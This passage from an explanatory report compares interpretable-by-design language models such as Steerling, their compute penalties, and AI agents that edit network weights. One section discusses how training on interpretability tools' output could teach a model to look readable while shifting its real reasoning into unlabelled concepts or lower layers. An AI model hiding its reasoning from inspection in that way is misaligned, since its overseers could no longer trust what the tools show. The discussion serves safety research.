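At the levels that do match, the most useful result would be the difference in loss, which could be converted into a compute multiplier. Madsen and colleagues plot the best losses but don't state the difference as a number. Their evidence suggests the gap doesn't grow quickly over this range, but it doesn't establish how large the gap is or whether it stays constant beyond the range.

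Training Steerling took 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times as many as the largest compute level. Its loss was 2.72 nats. The fit to the smaller diffusion models with concepts had predicted 2.61, and a simpler power law had predicted 2.25. The prediction of 2.61 is fairly close for such a long extrapolation, but it only shows that the loss of a model with concepts is roughly predictable. Measuring how much the concepts worsen the loss at this size would require a comparison with an ordinary model of 8 billion weights trained the same way, which the researchers don't report.

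The researchers also found that interpretability improved with compute. In both families with concepts, models from larger training runs detected the named concepts better and relied less on the residual. The tokens that each concept favoured also fitted its name better. But these trends start from the same small models that the concept layer handicaps, so part of the improvement may come from that handicap shrinking as the models get larger.

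### Comparisons with other models

Madsen and colleagues instead compared Steerling with open models of similar size, released between 2023 and early 2025, that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. The first column shows the average score on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics. The second shows the average score on six tests taken after further training to follow instructions.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-following version |
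|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6% | 33.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.2% | 27.9% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0% | 55.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 60.4% | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8% | 54.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 51.7% |

The six other base models average 57.8%. Steerling is about 11% below that in relative terms, consistent with the paper's figure of roughly 10%. It beats the two weakest models and is nearly 16 percentage points behind the best. The gap is wider among the instruction-following versions, where Steerling's average is about 26% below its peers' average.

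These comparisons are weak evidence about the concept layer's effect, because the models also differ in their data, training methods and amount of compute. Steerling's training masked more and more of the text as it went on, which left the model with little context, and scores on the MMLU exam questions fell by about a quarter from their peak. The training text also contained little mathematics or code. A second stage of 150 billion tokens corrected both problems and raised the MMLU score from about 30% to 46%. Steerling shows that a model with a concept layer can be useful, but an ordinary model trained on the same data with better methods might have done much better.

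### The route around the concepts

The drop in performance from a strict bottleneck is easier to see. The 2025 design had no residual, so every prediction had to pass through the named and unlabelled concepts. Madsen and colleagues compared versions with and without a residual in models of about 1.5 billion weights. Without it, the loss was higher from the beginning and stayed higher. On HellaSwag, a test that asks for the most plausible of four endings to a passage, the model scored about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing gives 25%, so removing the residual erased almost half of the model's lead over guessing.

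The researchers kept the residual because they didn't know how the penalty for removing it would grow with model size. The modest performance loss they report is therefore for a model that can bypass its concept layer. That penalty is surprisingly large, given that the stricter model still had more than 100,000 unlabelled concepts to use. The layer's form was partly responsible, since the unlabelled concepts in these models were all combinations of just 256 basic patterns.

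By contrast, Guide Labs reported that removing the residual from the finished Steerling had only a small effect on several tests. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a network may need the residual while it is learning and depend on it less once the concepts work well. Training also removed some of the residual at random, which prepared Steerling to work without it. A designer could try phasing out the residual during training, but neither result shows that a large model could finish training that way without losing performance.

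### Steering with concepts

If concepts control the output, changing them should change what the model writes. Steerling's method adds a concept's pattern to the hidden states in the later transformer layers, as well as at the end. Most steering methods have to estimate this pattern from examples, but here it is already one of the model's weights.

This didn't work well at first. Near the end of the first training stage, Madsen and colleagues tried to steer the model towards 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model rated from 0 to 2 how strongly each text expressed the concept and how well written it was:

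| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after the first stage | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after the second stage | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two ratings, so it is low if either is low. After the first stage, steering expressed the concept more strongly than a prompt did but produced worse writing. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered toward them. The researchers attributed this to the lack of such steering in training, which meant the model had not learned how to respond to it.

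They therefore added four short steering phases to the second stage. In these phases, they added a concept's pattern at the tokens it applied to and rewarded the model for activating the concept and predicting words typical of it. In a smaller experiment that isolated this change, the combined score rose from 1.09 to 1.19, and results on other tests barely changed. Steering the final model still worked only about as well as naming the concept in a prompt had worked before the second stage.

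Suppressing a concept has side effects too. Steerling has about 135,000 concepts but only 4,096 numbers in its hidden state, so the concepts' patterns must overlap. The weights for its 100,000 tokens must overlap for the same reason. When the researchers subtracted the contribution of a concept about academic and commercial publishing, unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" became more likely, because the concept had been lowering their scores. They fixed this by subtracting only the positive contributions. The exact split into concept contributions made the fault easy to find, but having a separate activation for every concept hadn't prevented it.

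Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) tests Steerling on prompts designed to produce harmful answers about weapons, self-harm and similar subjects. Suppressing the relevant concepts, or copying in the concept activations of the reply "I cannot help with that", reduced the share of harmful answers from 80% to 29%. This was a bigger improvement than the company got by training an ordinary 8-billion-weight model on 10,000 corrected examples. Guide Labs doesn't report how often these changes make Steerling refuse harmless requests, and says it has only begun to test the method's reliability.

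### The transformer beneath the concepts

The main objection to Steerling is that its concept layer comes after nearly all the computation. The 32 layers below it are an ordinary dense transformer with about 96% of the weights, and their weights and components aren't readable. If the model completes "17 × 24 =" with "408", the concept layer might show that "arithmetic" contributed most to the score, but not how the layers below did the multiplication.

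A commenter in a Hacker News discussion of Steerling wrote that without an account of how a model reasons, "you're still explaining shadows on the wall". Julius Adebayo, Guide Labs' chief executive, replied under the name adebayoj. He mostly agreed, but said that Steerling does more than attribute answers to tokens, and that its architecture and training force it to show which concept was responsible for each piece of text.

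Madsen and colleagues define the claim more narrowly, saying that inherent interpretability guarantees answers to specific questions, such as which concepts contributed to a token's score, but doesn't make every neuron or attention head understandable. This is a reasonable reply to the charge of overclaiming, but they concede the substance of the objection. The guarantee covers only the final step from concepts to scores. Finding out why a concept became active still requires studying the transformer with the same tools used on any other.

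Guide Labs' Steerling can estimate which words in the prompt influenced an output by comparing each word with a mask, which the model has learned to treat as missing information. It can also find similar passages in the training text. Adebayo described these passages as the data that caused the output, but Madsen and colleagues say that similarity doesn't show causation. Neither feature shows the steps that lead from the prompt or the training text to the output.

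### Explanations that only look right

A second worry is that training on concept labels could teach a model to look interpretable. *Steerling-8B*, a post on the LessWrong mirror GreaterWrong, calls the method an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the output of the tools meant to inspect it. The model may learn to produce the output the tool is meant to find while its real reasoning moves somewhere the tool can't detect. The post suggests that Steerling's concepts might then have no causal effect on its decisions.

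That can't be entirely right for the final step, because removing a concept's contribution changes the score by exactly that amount. But the concept's name can be wrong or incomplete. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a concept called "sports" could also encode gender. The explanation would then mislead anyone who read only the name, even though the reported contribution was correct.

The main check on whether Steerling's concepts match their names is limited. A language model rated how well the tokens each concept favoured matched its name, and Steerling averaged 3.77 out of 5. This tests a concept's effect on the output, but it could miss a hidden second meaning in what activates the concept. The same model had also tagged the text and named the concepts, so it may repeat its earlier mistakes when rating them.

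Steerling's training probably puts little pressure on it to hide anything, because it rewards recognising what a text is about and doesn't penalise having particular concepts active. That pressure could grow if future training rewards models for using some concepts in their decisions and not others, as Madsen and colleagues suggest it could. A model could then earn the reward by moving the same reasoning into its unlabelled concepts or the layers below.

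### Smaller models and stricter definitions

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, propose a more demanding test of whether a concept matches its name. If a person edits a picture to make an apple look bigger, the score for a concept called "size" should rise. The same test could work for text, where making a passage more sarcastic should raise the "sarcasm" score.

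They also require that the output depend only on concepts the user understands, and that the user can follow how those concepts combine. Steerling doesn't meet the first of these, because its residual and unlabelled concepts can change the answer while every named concept stays the same.

Barbiero and colleagues report that language models built according to their theory matched equivalent opaque ones, and conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability comes from poor design. Their result supports Guide Labs' view that the loss in performance can be small, but it doesn't extend to models of Steerling's size. Other researchers have built language models around several fixed meanings for each word, or around groups of similar training examples, but Madsen and colleagues say these are all much smaller than Steerling.

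Outside researchers can inspect and steer Steerling because Guide Labs released the model's weights and the code to run it. The release doesn't include the training code, so repeating the scaling study would require rebuilding much of the method from the paper.

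## How large is the penalty when the designs are compared?

The reported penalties range from almost nothing to 1,000 times as much compute, and the designs with the smallest penalties usually make the smallest share of the computation readable. The designers measured these penalties in different ways, so comparing them requires a common unit.

### Loss gaps, multipliers and test scores

Researchers can compare a legible and a dense model in three ways. The loss gap is the difference in their losses when both are given the same compute. The compute multiplier is the ratio of the compute they need to reach the same loss. The benchmark gap is the difference in their test scores.

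A scaling law turns a loss gap into a multiplier. In the small next-token models that Madsen and colleagues trained without concepts, the best loss fell roughly as compute to the power −0.06. Suppose a legible model's loss is r times that of a dense model with the same compute, and both improve at this rate. To catch up, the legible model needs

m = r^(1/0.06)

times as much compute:

| Loss above the dense model's | Compute multiplier |
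|---|---|
| 1% | 1.18 |
| 5% | 2.25 |
| 10% | 4.9 |
| 32% | 100 |
| 51% | 1,000 |

Small differences in loss therefore correspond to large differences in compute. Madsen and colleagues let each training run miss its compute target by up to 15%, and a 15% miss changes the loss by only about 0.8%.

For large models the multipliers are higher, because part of the loss never goes away. Text is not fully predictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss left. With a floor L∞, the law becomes

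L = L∞ + A / C^γ

If the floor is 1.86 nats, as Madsen and colleagues estimate for ordinary next-token models, and γ is 0.15, then closing a 1% gap at a loss of 3.1 nats takes 1.18 times the compute, as before. With about 5,600 times as much compute, the loss falls to 2.2 nats, which is 0.34 above the floor. A 1% gap is then 0.022 nats, or 6.5% of the remaining 0.34, and closing it takes about 1.5 times the compute. Closing a 5% gap takes about 6.5 times the compute.

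It is much harder to estimate the penalty from benchmark gaps. Models can earn some points by guessing, a test may cover knowledge that one model's training data happened to contain, and the models often differ in compute as well. The open models that scored about 10% higher than Steerling had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. By the simple power law, that much more compute lowers the loss by 4% to 15%, so they should have scored higher even if Steerling's concept layer had not hurt its performance at all.

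### The designs side by side

In the last column, "converted" marks multipliers calculated by applying the simple power law to a loss gap. "Not comparable" means a multiplier can't be calculated from the published results.

| Design | What becomes readable | Largest model | Reported penalty | How measured, and by whom | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Single connections | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100–1,000 times the compute | Equal ability; Gao and colleagues | 100–1,000 |
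| KAN with a curve on every connection | The shape of each connection | 14 million weights | Loss about 0.25 nats higher | Equal size; Alves and Vicente | 3 or more (converted) |
| Concept bottleneck without a residual | The last step | 1.5 billion weights | 31% instead of 36% on HellaSwag | Against the same design with a residual; Madsen and colleagues | Not comparable |
| Steerling | Most of the last step | 8 billion weights | Scores about 10% lower | Against models with more compute; Madsen and colleagues | Not comparable |
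| Sparse attention | Which tokens and components exchange information | 7 billion weights | Loss of 2.29 instead of 2.25 nats | Before and after retraining; Draye and colleagues | 1.3 (converted) |
| SoLU with LayerNorm | More of the neurons, at their strongest | 50 billion weights | Equal to a change in size of 5% or less | Equal training; Elhage and colleagues | About 1.05 at most |
| Gradient routing, newer version | Where one subject is stored | 254 million weights | 5% more compute on other subjects | Equal loss; Shilov and colleagues | 1.05 |
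| GRAM | Where several subjects are stored | 5 billion weights | Almost none on general text | Equal compute, at 800 million weights; Roland and colleagues | About 1 |
| EMO | Which experts serve a subject | 14 billion weights | 63.1% instead of 63.9% on nine tests | Against a standard mixture of experts; Wang, Bhagia and Min | Not comparable |
| Standard mixture of experts | Which experts handled a token | 14 billion weights in this comparison | None; 60.1% against 54.1% for a dense model | Equal active weights and data; Wang, Bhagia and Min | Below 1 |

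Every figure except the KAN's comes from the people who designed the model. The converted multipliers are also rough, because the exponent comes from small models trained on web pages. The KAN's multiplier is probably too low, since a spline needs far more arithmetic per weight than an ordinary connection.

The larger KAN language model, in which groups of units share their curves, had a loss 5.2% above an ordinary model's. By the same conversion, it would need about 2.3 times the compute to match the ordinary model. It also ran at less than 60% of the speed, so catching up would take about four times as long on the same graphics processor.

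The size of Steerling's concept layer sets a lower limit on the model's multiplier. The layer holds 4% of the weights, and each token has to pass through it. Madsen and colleagues expect this share to fall below 1% in frontier models, because the layer grows in proportion to the model's width and the rest of the network grows faster. The limit includes only the extra arithmetic, so any harm the concepts do to the predictions would raise the multiplier further.

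### Does more readability cost more?

The penalty mostly grows with the amount of detail a design makes legible. A design that shows where a subject is stored needs about 5% more compute, one that shows which tokens and components exchange information needs around 30% more, and one that makes single connections readable needs at least 100 times as much. SoLU showed the same trade-off within one design. It initially needed about 1.4 to 2 times the compute of a standard model, assuming both train on the same number of tokens. Adding LayerNorm removed that penalty but probably let superposition back in.

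KANs only seem to break the pattern. Every one of their connections can be plotted, but in a language model the curves' inputs have no clear meaning, so the plots make little readable. The converted multiplier is only about 3, but that is a large penalty for so little readability.

The concept bottleneck without a residual is a more serious exception. It exposes only the last step, much of which consists of unlabelled concepts, but it still lost almost half of its lead over guessing. A bottleneck restricts which information can reach the output, whereas weight sparsity mainly restricts how the network arranges its computation. The penalty therefore depends on the kind of constraint as well as on how much it reveals.

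Part of the penalty for weight sparsity may also come from the hardware. If the figure of 100 to 1,000 counts multiplications by zero, then running one of the sparsest models, with one nonzero weight in 1,000, takes only 0.1 to 1 times as much useful arithmetic as running a dense model of equal ability. Readable connections might then require fairly little computation in principle, though they would still require a lot on any chip that anyone is likely to build.

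How steep the pattern looks depends on what counts as legible. Gao and colleagues at Peking University surveyed legible language models and concluded that a model can be interpretable and still perform well. Their survey includes mixtures of experts, which perform well but mostly show only which experts process each token.

### What post-hoc replacements lose

The alternative is to train a dense model and explain it afterwards. Besides sparse autoencoders, researchers use transcoders, which imitate a whole block of neurons with a wider block in which few units are active. These replacements run only during analysis, so they don't affect the model's users. If researchers run the model with a replacement in place, its loss rises, and the increase measures how much the explanation leaves out.

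In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, Bushnaq (2024) expressed this rise in terms of compute. Inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time into a language model usually made it predict about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. That was for a single layer, and tracing a circuit requires autoencoders at several. On this scale, the gap between the model and its explanation was nearly as large as the gap between a dense transformer and a weight-sparse one.

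Published results often looked much better because they used another measure, the share of the loss recovered. Suppose a model has a loss of 3 nats, deleting a layer's activations raises it to 10, and replacing them with an autoencoder's version raises it to 3.2. The autoencoder has recovered 6.8 of the 7 nats, or 97%. But the loss is still 6.7% above the original, so by the simple power law the model has lost about two thirds of its effective compute. Bushnaq noted that the starting loss also matters, since going from 1.5 to 2.0 nats is far worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0. By the same law, the first increase reduces effective compute by a factor of about 120 and the second by a factor of about 6.

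Leo Gao, who later led OpenAI's work on weight-sparse transformers, agreed that effective compute was the better measure. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, also agreed, but warned that the correct scaling curve is usually hard to find and said he normally reports the plain change in loss.

Bushnaq's estimate is two years old, and newer replacements may lose less. Some researchers have stopped using replacements and gone back to studying the neurons themselves.

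### Are ordinary neurons readable already?

Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. He had helped to find some of that evidence. If he is right, legible designs solve a problem that ordinary networks mostly don't have.

The essay starts with InceptionV1, an early image classifier with a well-known neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that the two share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same training data,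 but with architectural improvements that other designers had introduced to help deep layers learn, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret.

He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones used broader concepts rather than putting unrelated things together. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for cars where a larger one had neurons for many kinds of car. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues responded differently to a shortage of neurons, but their features were unrelated by design, so they had no broader concept to use.

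Cammarata examined Qwen3-32B, a dense language model. He treated the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately, calling them poles, and estimates that roughly 90% of the poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures came from a neuron gradually detecting more things during training. One that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

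These numbers depend heavily on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before a researcher may ignore it. Cammarata acknowledges both problems, calls the essay a working hypothesis and advises against relying on any single score. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Better tools and newer models could explain much of the difference, but a looser standard could too.

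The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports firmer tests. In one, setting the weakest 92.2% of expert-neuron activations to zero on each pass through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, raised the loss by 2.9%. By the simple power law, that corresponds to about 1.6 times the compute, far less than Bushnaq's estimate for an autoencoder. But an autoencoder is supposed to supply the readable units, whereas removing weak activations only reduces the number of neurons that someone still has to explain.

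AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron they studied. Given the description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This test is fairly easy because the comparison passages were random text, and text that activates a Colorado neuron is easier to tell from random text than from text that activates a Utah neuron. Simulating a neuron, by predicting its activations from the description, is harder. Where a neuron was strongly active, the predicted activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from deleting it.

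Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found independent support by looking at what neurons add to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" for both the Gospel writer and John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool. The neuron looks polysemantic when judged by what activates it, but it contributes the same thing each time. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Facts were still spread over many neurons, though these usually represented something related to the fact.

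In a late-November reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) questioned the extent of the sparsity results. The study measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Goodfire's 92.2% figure also left out a shared expert that runs on every token. With that expert counted, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 8%.

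Other researchers doubt the broader claim. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Nanda found the work interesting but said it doesn't change the overall picture much. The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the leading companies can check whether the results hold for those companies' unpublished architectures, though at least some of the results probably do.

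Even if Cammarata's 90% figure is right, it applies only to neurons, not to the connections between them. A reader who had a good label for each of the 286,000 neurons that Gemma 3 needs for one token would still have to understand the dense weights connecting them. By contrast, the string-closing circuit in OpenAI's sparse model has only 12 nodes and 9 edges. If ordinary neurons are already clean, designs such as SoLU, which mainly offer cleaner neurons, would lose most of their purpose, but weight sparsity would still be useful because it reduces the number of connections.

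### How long a delay, and who would accept it?

A compute multiplier can also be expressed as time. If better methods reduce the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of g each year, then a developer with a fixed budget has to wait

ln(m) / ln(g)

years before a legible model can match today's dense one. The right value of g is uncertain, so here are the delays for two assumed rates:

| Compute multiplier | Threefold gain a year | Tenfold gain a year |
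|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 16 days | 8 days |
| 1.3 | 3 months | 6 weeks |
| 3 | 1 year | 6 months |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 6.3 years | 3 years |

Faster progress shortens the wait, but it also means that each year of delay creates a larger gap in ability. The calculation also assumes that legible models benefit from the same improvements, but weight-sparse models would miss any that come from chips or software tuned for dense matrices. Even after the wait, a weight-sparse model would still need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for every answer as a dense model of equal ability.

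No company competing at the frontier is likely to accept that, although the leading companies have reasons to want legibility. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that many of the risks of generative AI ultimately result from its opacity. But he also described the technology's progress as "inexorable", which suggests that companies might adopt methods that fit into normal development but are unlikely to adopt ones that delay it by years.

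Reading existing models causes no delay, so companies have a reason to prefer it. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. Among the legible designs, GRAM and gradient routing are the easiest to justify commercially, because they delay a developer by a few weeks at most and provide a useful feature, such as the ability to switch off a model's knowledge of virology for most customers.

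Larger multipliers are practical where a small model is good enough. Training a dense model the size of the smallest GPT-2 on 10 billion tokens takes about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. A thousand times that is about a tenth of the compute Guide Labs used for Steerling. A company could therefore train an equally capable weight-sparse model for a narrow job, such as filtering messages, if the circuits stayed readable at a size nobody has yet reached.

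## Would a legible network be easier for an AI to rewrite?

Small edits would probably be easier for an AI to make in a legible network, because it could see what a part connects to before changing it. Legibility would help less with inventing a better algorithm. AI agents don't always need legibility, since they can already edit some dense networks, sometimes by adding new parts and leaving the tangled ones alone.

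### Four steps

To rewrite a network, an AI has to find the part responsible for a behaviour, predict what a change to it would do, make the change, and check for side effects. Making the change is easy in any network, because a weight is a number in a file. Legibility should help most with finding the part and predicting the effect of a change. To check for side effects, the AI has to run even a legible network on many kinds of input, although a change can spread along fewer routes when most connection weights are zero.

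The difficulty also depends on how much the AI would change. A small edit alters a fact or a rule but keeps the network's method, while a redesign replaces the method.

### Reversing a quotation mark

The string-closing circuit in OpenAI's sparse model shows what a small edit might involve. This is an exercise on paper, not a reported experiment. Suppose an AI wants the model to close every string with the wrong quotation mark. In the circuit, an attention head finds the opening mark with the help of a detector neuron and copies the type that a second neuron has recorded. The AI could try reversing the sign of a single weight, but it matters which one:

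| Weight reversed | Closing mark | What else might change |
|---|---|---|
| From the recorded type to the head's value | Wrong, because the head now copies the opposite type | Anything else that uses this value |
| From the type neuron to the residual stream | Wrong, for the same reason | Everything that reads the type from the stream |
| From the detector to the head's key | Unreliable, because the head now avoids the opening mark | Anything else that uses this key |

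The first choice is the best because it leaves the type in the stream correct for other parts of the model. But reversing that weight may not be enough. The function these neurons apply can produce large positive outputs but none below about −0.17, so the type neuron may give 1 for a double mark and only −0.1 for a single one. Suppose a constant later in the circuit makes up for this, and the score of the double mark minus that of the single mark is

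4t − 1

where t is the neuron's output. The difference is 3 after a double mark and −1.4 after a single one, so the model closes both correctly. Reversing only the weight gives −4t − 1, which is −5 and −0.6, and the model would close every string with a single mark. The AI would have to reverse the constant too. It could work this out from the circuit without running the model.

It would also have to check the 32 connections that Gao and colleagues counted between the circuit's four main components and the rest of the network. If one of them carries the head's value to a part with a different function, the edit would disturb that function. Tracing 32 connections is manageable, but four such components in a dense model with a residual stream of 2,048 channels would have about 16,000.

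The prediction could still be wrong. A pruned circuit can leave out steps that the full model uses, as Drori found in a replication, and another route through the model might produce the correct mark anyway. The AI would have to test the edit on the full model.

### When a small edit isn't enough

The bracket-counting circuit is a harder case because its method is faulty. It relies on an average over all the tokens so far, and a flat list with one opening bracket in ten tokens has the same average as a nested list with two in twenty. No threshold can separate them, so slightly adjusting the existing weights won't fix the fault.

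A redesign could. Suppose a second attention head averages a marker that is 1 on the first token and 0 elsewhere. After n tokens, this average is 1/n. If k is the number of opening brackets, the model can then calculate

k/n − 1.5/n

which is positive only if there are at least two. It gives −0.05 for the flat list and 0.025 for the nested one. The gap narrows as the text gets longer, and the circuit would still count brackets that belong to something else, such as an earlier comment. A reader can see the fault in the original circuit, but the idea of dividing by the length has to come from somewhere else.

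### Changing a fact in a dense model

Researchers have been editing dense language models for years without making them legible first. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes a single fact, such as the city where a landmark stands. It treats one of the model's weight matrices, W, as a lookup table. A pattern k that represents the subject goes in, and information about the subject, Wk, comes out. The simplest edit that makes the table return v instead is

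W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

For another subject with the pattern k′, this changes the output by

(k · k′) / (k · k) × (v − Wk)

If the two patterns are perpendicular, the other subject's output stays the same. If they have equal length and overlap by 0.087, as some pairs must when 400 patterns share 100 dimensions, that output shifts by nearly 9% of the intended change. ROME uses a refined formula that protects common patterns, but it can't remove the overlap. A network that gave each subject its own unit would avoid this side effect.

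ROME's designers chose where to edit by corrupting the model's input, then restoring internal activations a few at a time to see which ones made the model recall the fact again. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that this tracing did not predict which layer was best to edit. An edit can succeed in a layer that isn't the fact's main source, because it only has to override what the other layers contribute. So knowing where a network stores something may help an editor less than expected. Readable weights would also show how later parts of the network use the information.

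### AI agents as editors

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (November 2026), Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could read and edit other networks' weights directly. They asked it to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small dense language model, better at mathematics without training it. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on the MATH-500 test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

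The edit removed an obstacle instead of improving the model's mathematics. In *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, Barry (2026) explains that the model kept repeating itself, and that 93% of its answers ran out of space before reaching a conclusion. While it repeated itself, its residual stream shifted in a consistent direction. Astra spent about eight hours editing two layers to push the other way, and ran the model 28 times. Barry got the same result with an eighth as many changed weights using linear programming, a standard optimisation method that took about a minute per run. On another small model that rarely repeated itself, Astra couldn't meaningfully improve the mathematics.

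Takehi and colleagues also showed Astra the 17,253 weights of a small network, and it correctly identified the game the network played as Breakout. Goedecke replied in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* (2026) that a skilled person could do this too. The network was already partly legible, because its inputs were squares of the game's grid with labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", and three lines of code turned the first layer's weights into a recognisable map of the game. Astra did worse without such clues. According to *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), it couldn't tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, but it could once it saw their attention patterns. The paper also warns that an AI may improve a test score by searching for an edit that works, without understanding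 the network.

In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) notes that some of the original experiments rest on only three or four correct answers to toy problems. Larger tests followed within weeks. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) gave AI agents 42 tasks on networks with 2,000 to 7 billion weights. The best agents could read small networks and write working controllers, but they couldn't yet patch language models or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one.

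### Written weights and learned weights

WEBench, a benchmark of 210 tasks on small networks, allows a rough comparison between networks that a program wrote and networks that learned from data. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) describe it in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*. Astra had to build, repair, edit, merge or analyse networks, and it could run a network at most 50 times per attempt:

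| Origin of the weights | What determines success | Attempts passed |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a program | The weights and the task description | 478 of 478 |
| Learned from data | The weights and the task description | 226 of 241 |
| Learned from data | Behaviour on real data that Astra couldn't see | 514 of 742 |

The last row also includes seven attempts in which Astra had to write a classifier from the names of the classes alone.

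Most of the failures also involved unseen data, which makes any edit harder to check, so this is weaker evidence for legibility than it looks. On tasks that didn't depend on unseen data, Astra passed all of those with written weights and 94% of those with learned ones. The tasks also differed in other ways, and some of the written networks weren't easy to read because the researchers had shuffled and rescaled their units to hide the design. An AI may only need a network to have a simple design, even if nobody can see it in the layout. A direct test would attempt the same edits on a sparse and a dense model with equal loss, then compare how often the edits worked and what else they changed.

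Many of the failures came at the prediction step. In one task, Astra had to merge pairs of similar dog breeds into single classes by rewriting a classifier's final layer. It used the average of the two breeds' weights, or something close to it, and failed all ten times. Suppose a photo of one breed scores 10 with its own weights and 2 with the other breed's. The average scores 6, so an unrelated class with a score of 7 wins. Taking the larger of the two values for each weight would have worked on eight of the ten networks. Astra found this rule after the researchers told it that the layer's inputs are never negative. In its original attempts, it could read every weight involved, but it chose the wrong rule and submitted its answer without testing it.

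Astra ran no network in 163 of its 243 failures. On tasks that depended on unseen data, it failed 41% of the attempts in which it ran no network and 20% of the others. These two groups of attempts involved different tasks, so testing may not explain the whole difference.

An AI's skill at editing can matter more than the network's legibility. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani gave other models 30 of the attempts on which Astra had done worst. Astra had passed 13 of them, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 29, although the networks were no easier to read.

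### Adding parts to a network nobody can read

An AI can also avoid most of the tangle by writing new parts. Rivadeneira Quintero (2026), in *Don't Train It, Write It*, had an agent built on Claude Opus 5.5 add skills to two dense language models with 1 to 1.5 billion weights. The agent designed extra neurons and attention heads, then put each group behind a gate:

new stream = old stream + g(x) × output of the new part

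The gate g(x) is zero unless the prompt matches a particular template. On other text, the new part adds nothing.

The agent could run the model 50 times in each session, on up to 512 prompts at a time. It wrote modules that multiply numbers of up to 20 digits, although it could test them only on numbers of up to six. In the final test, the modules solved every longer problem correctly. LoRA, a common low-compute fine-tuning method, scored at most 2.1% after training on as many examples as the agent could have run. The agent also wrote modules for six of the 24 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning test. Together they raised the 1.5-billion-weight model's score from 19.95 to 41.05, while a 7-billion-weight model from the same family scores about 35. On about a million tokens of unrelated text, the modified model's predictions were identical to the original's.

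The rules allowed the agent to edit the original weights, but it did so in only one of 55 sessions. It still had to read some of the dense model, for example to learn how the model represents digits and their positions. But it didn't have to work out how the model attempted multiplication, because the new part replaced that method entirely. For some tasks, the agent also had a manual from earlier sessions describing which designs had worked, but for two of the six reasoning tasks it had no such design to follow.

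The new modules are narrow and respond to a fixed style of prompt. When Rivadeneira Quintero reworded the prompts, one module's accuracy fell to 77%. Modules can also interfere with each other. In one of the two models, no multiplication module worked alongside the modules for tracking objects, because either the multiplication module lost its own answers or the tracking modules' answers changed. During development, a module whose gate opened at every new line broke another module. Four of the 45 finished modules had small side effects even when used alone, and five other sessions ran out of time without producing a module.

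### From programs to weights and back

Weights that come from a program are easier to rewrite because the AI can edit the program and recompile it. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, translates programs in a small language called RASP into the weights of a transformer. Someone has to know the algorithm before writing the program, so a compiler can't be used to explain a network that learned its algorithm through training.

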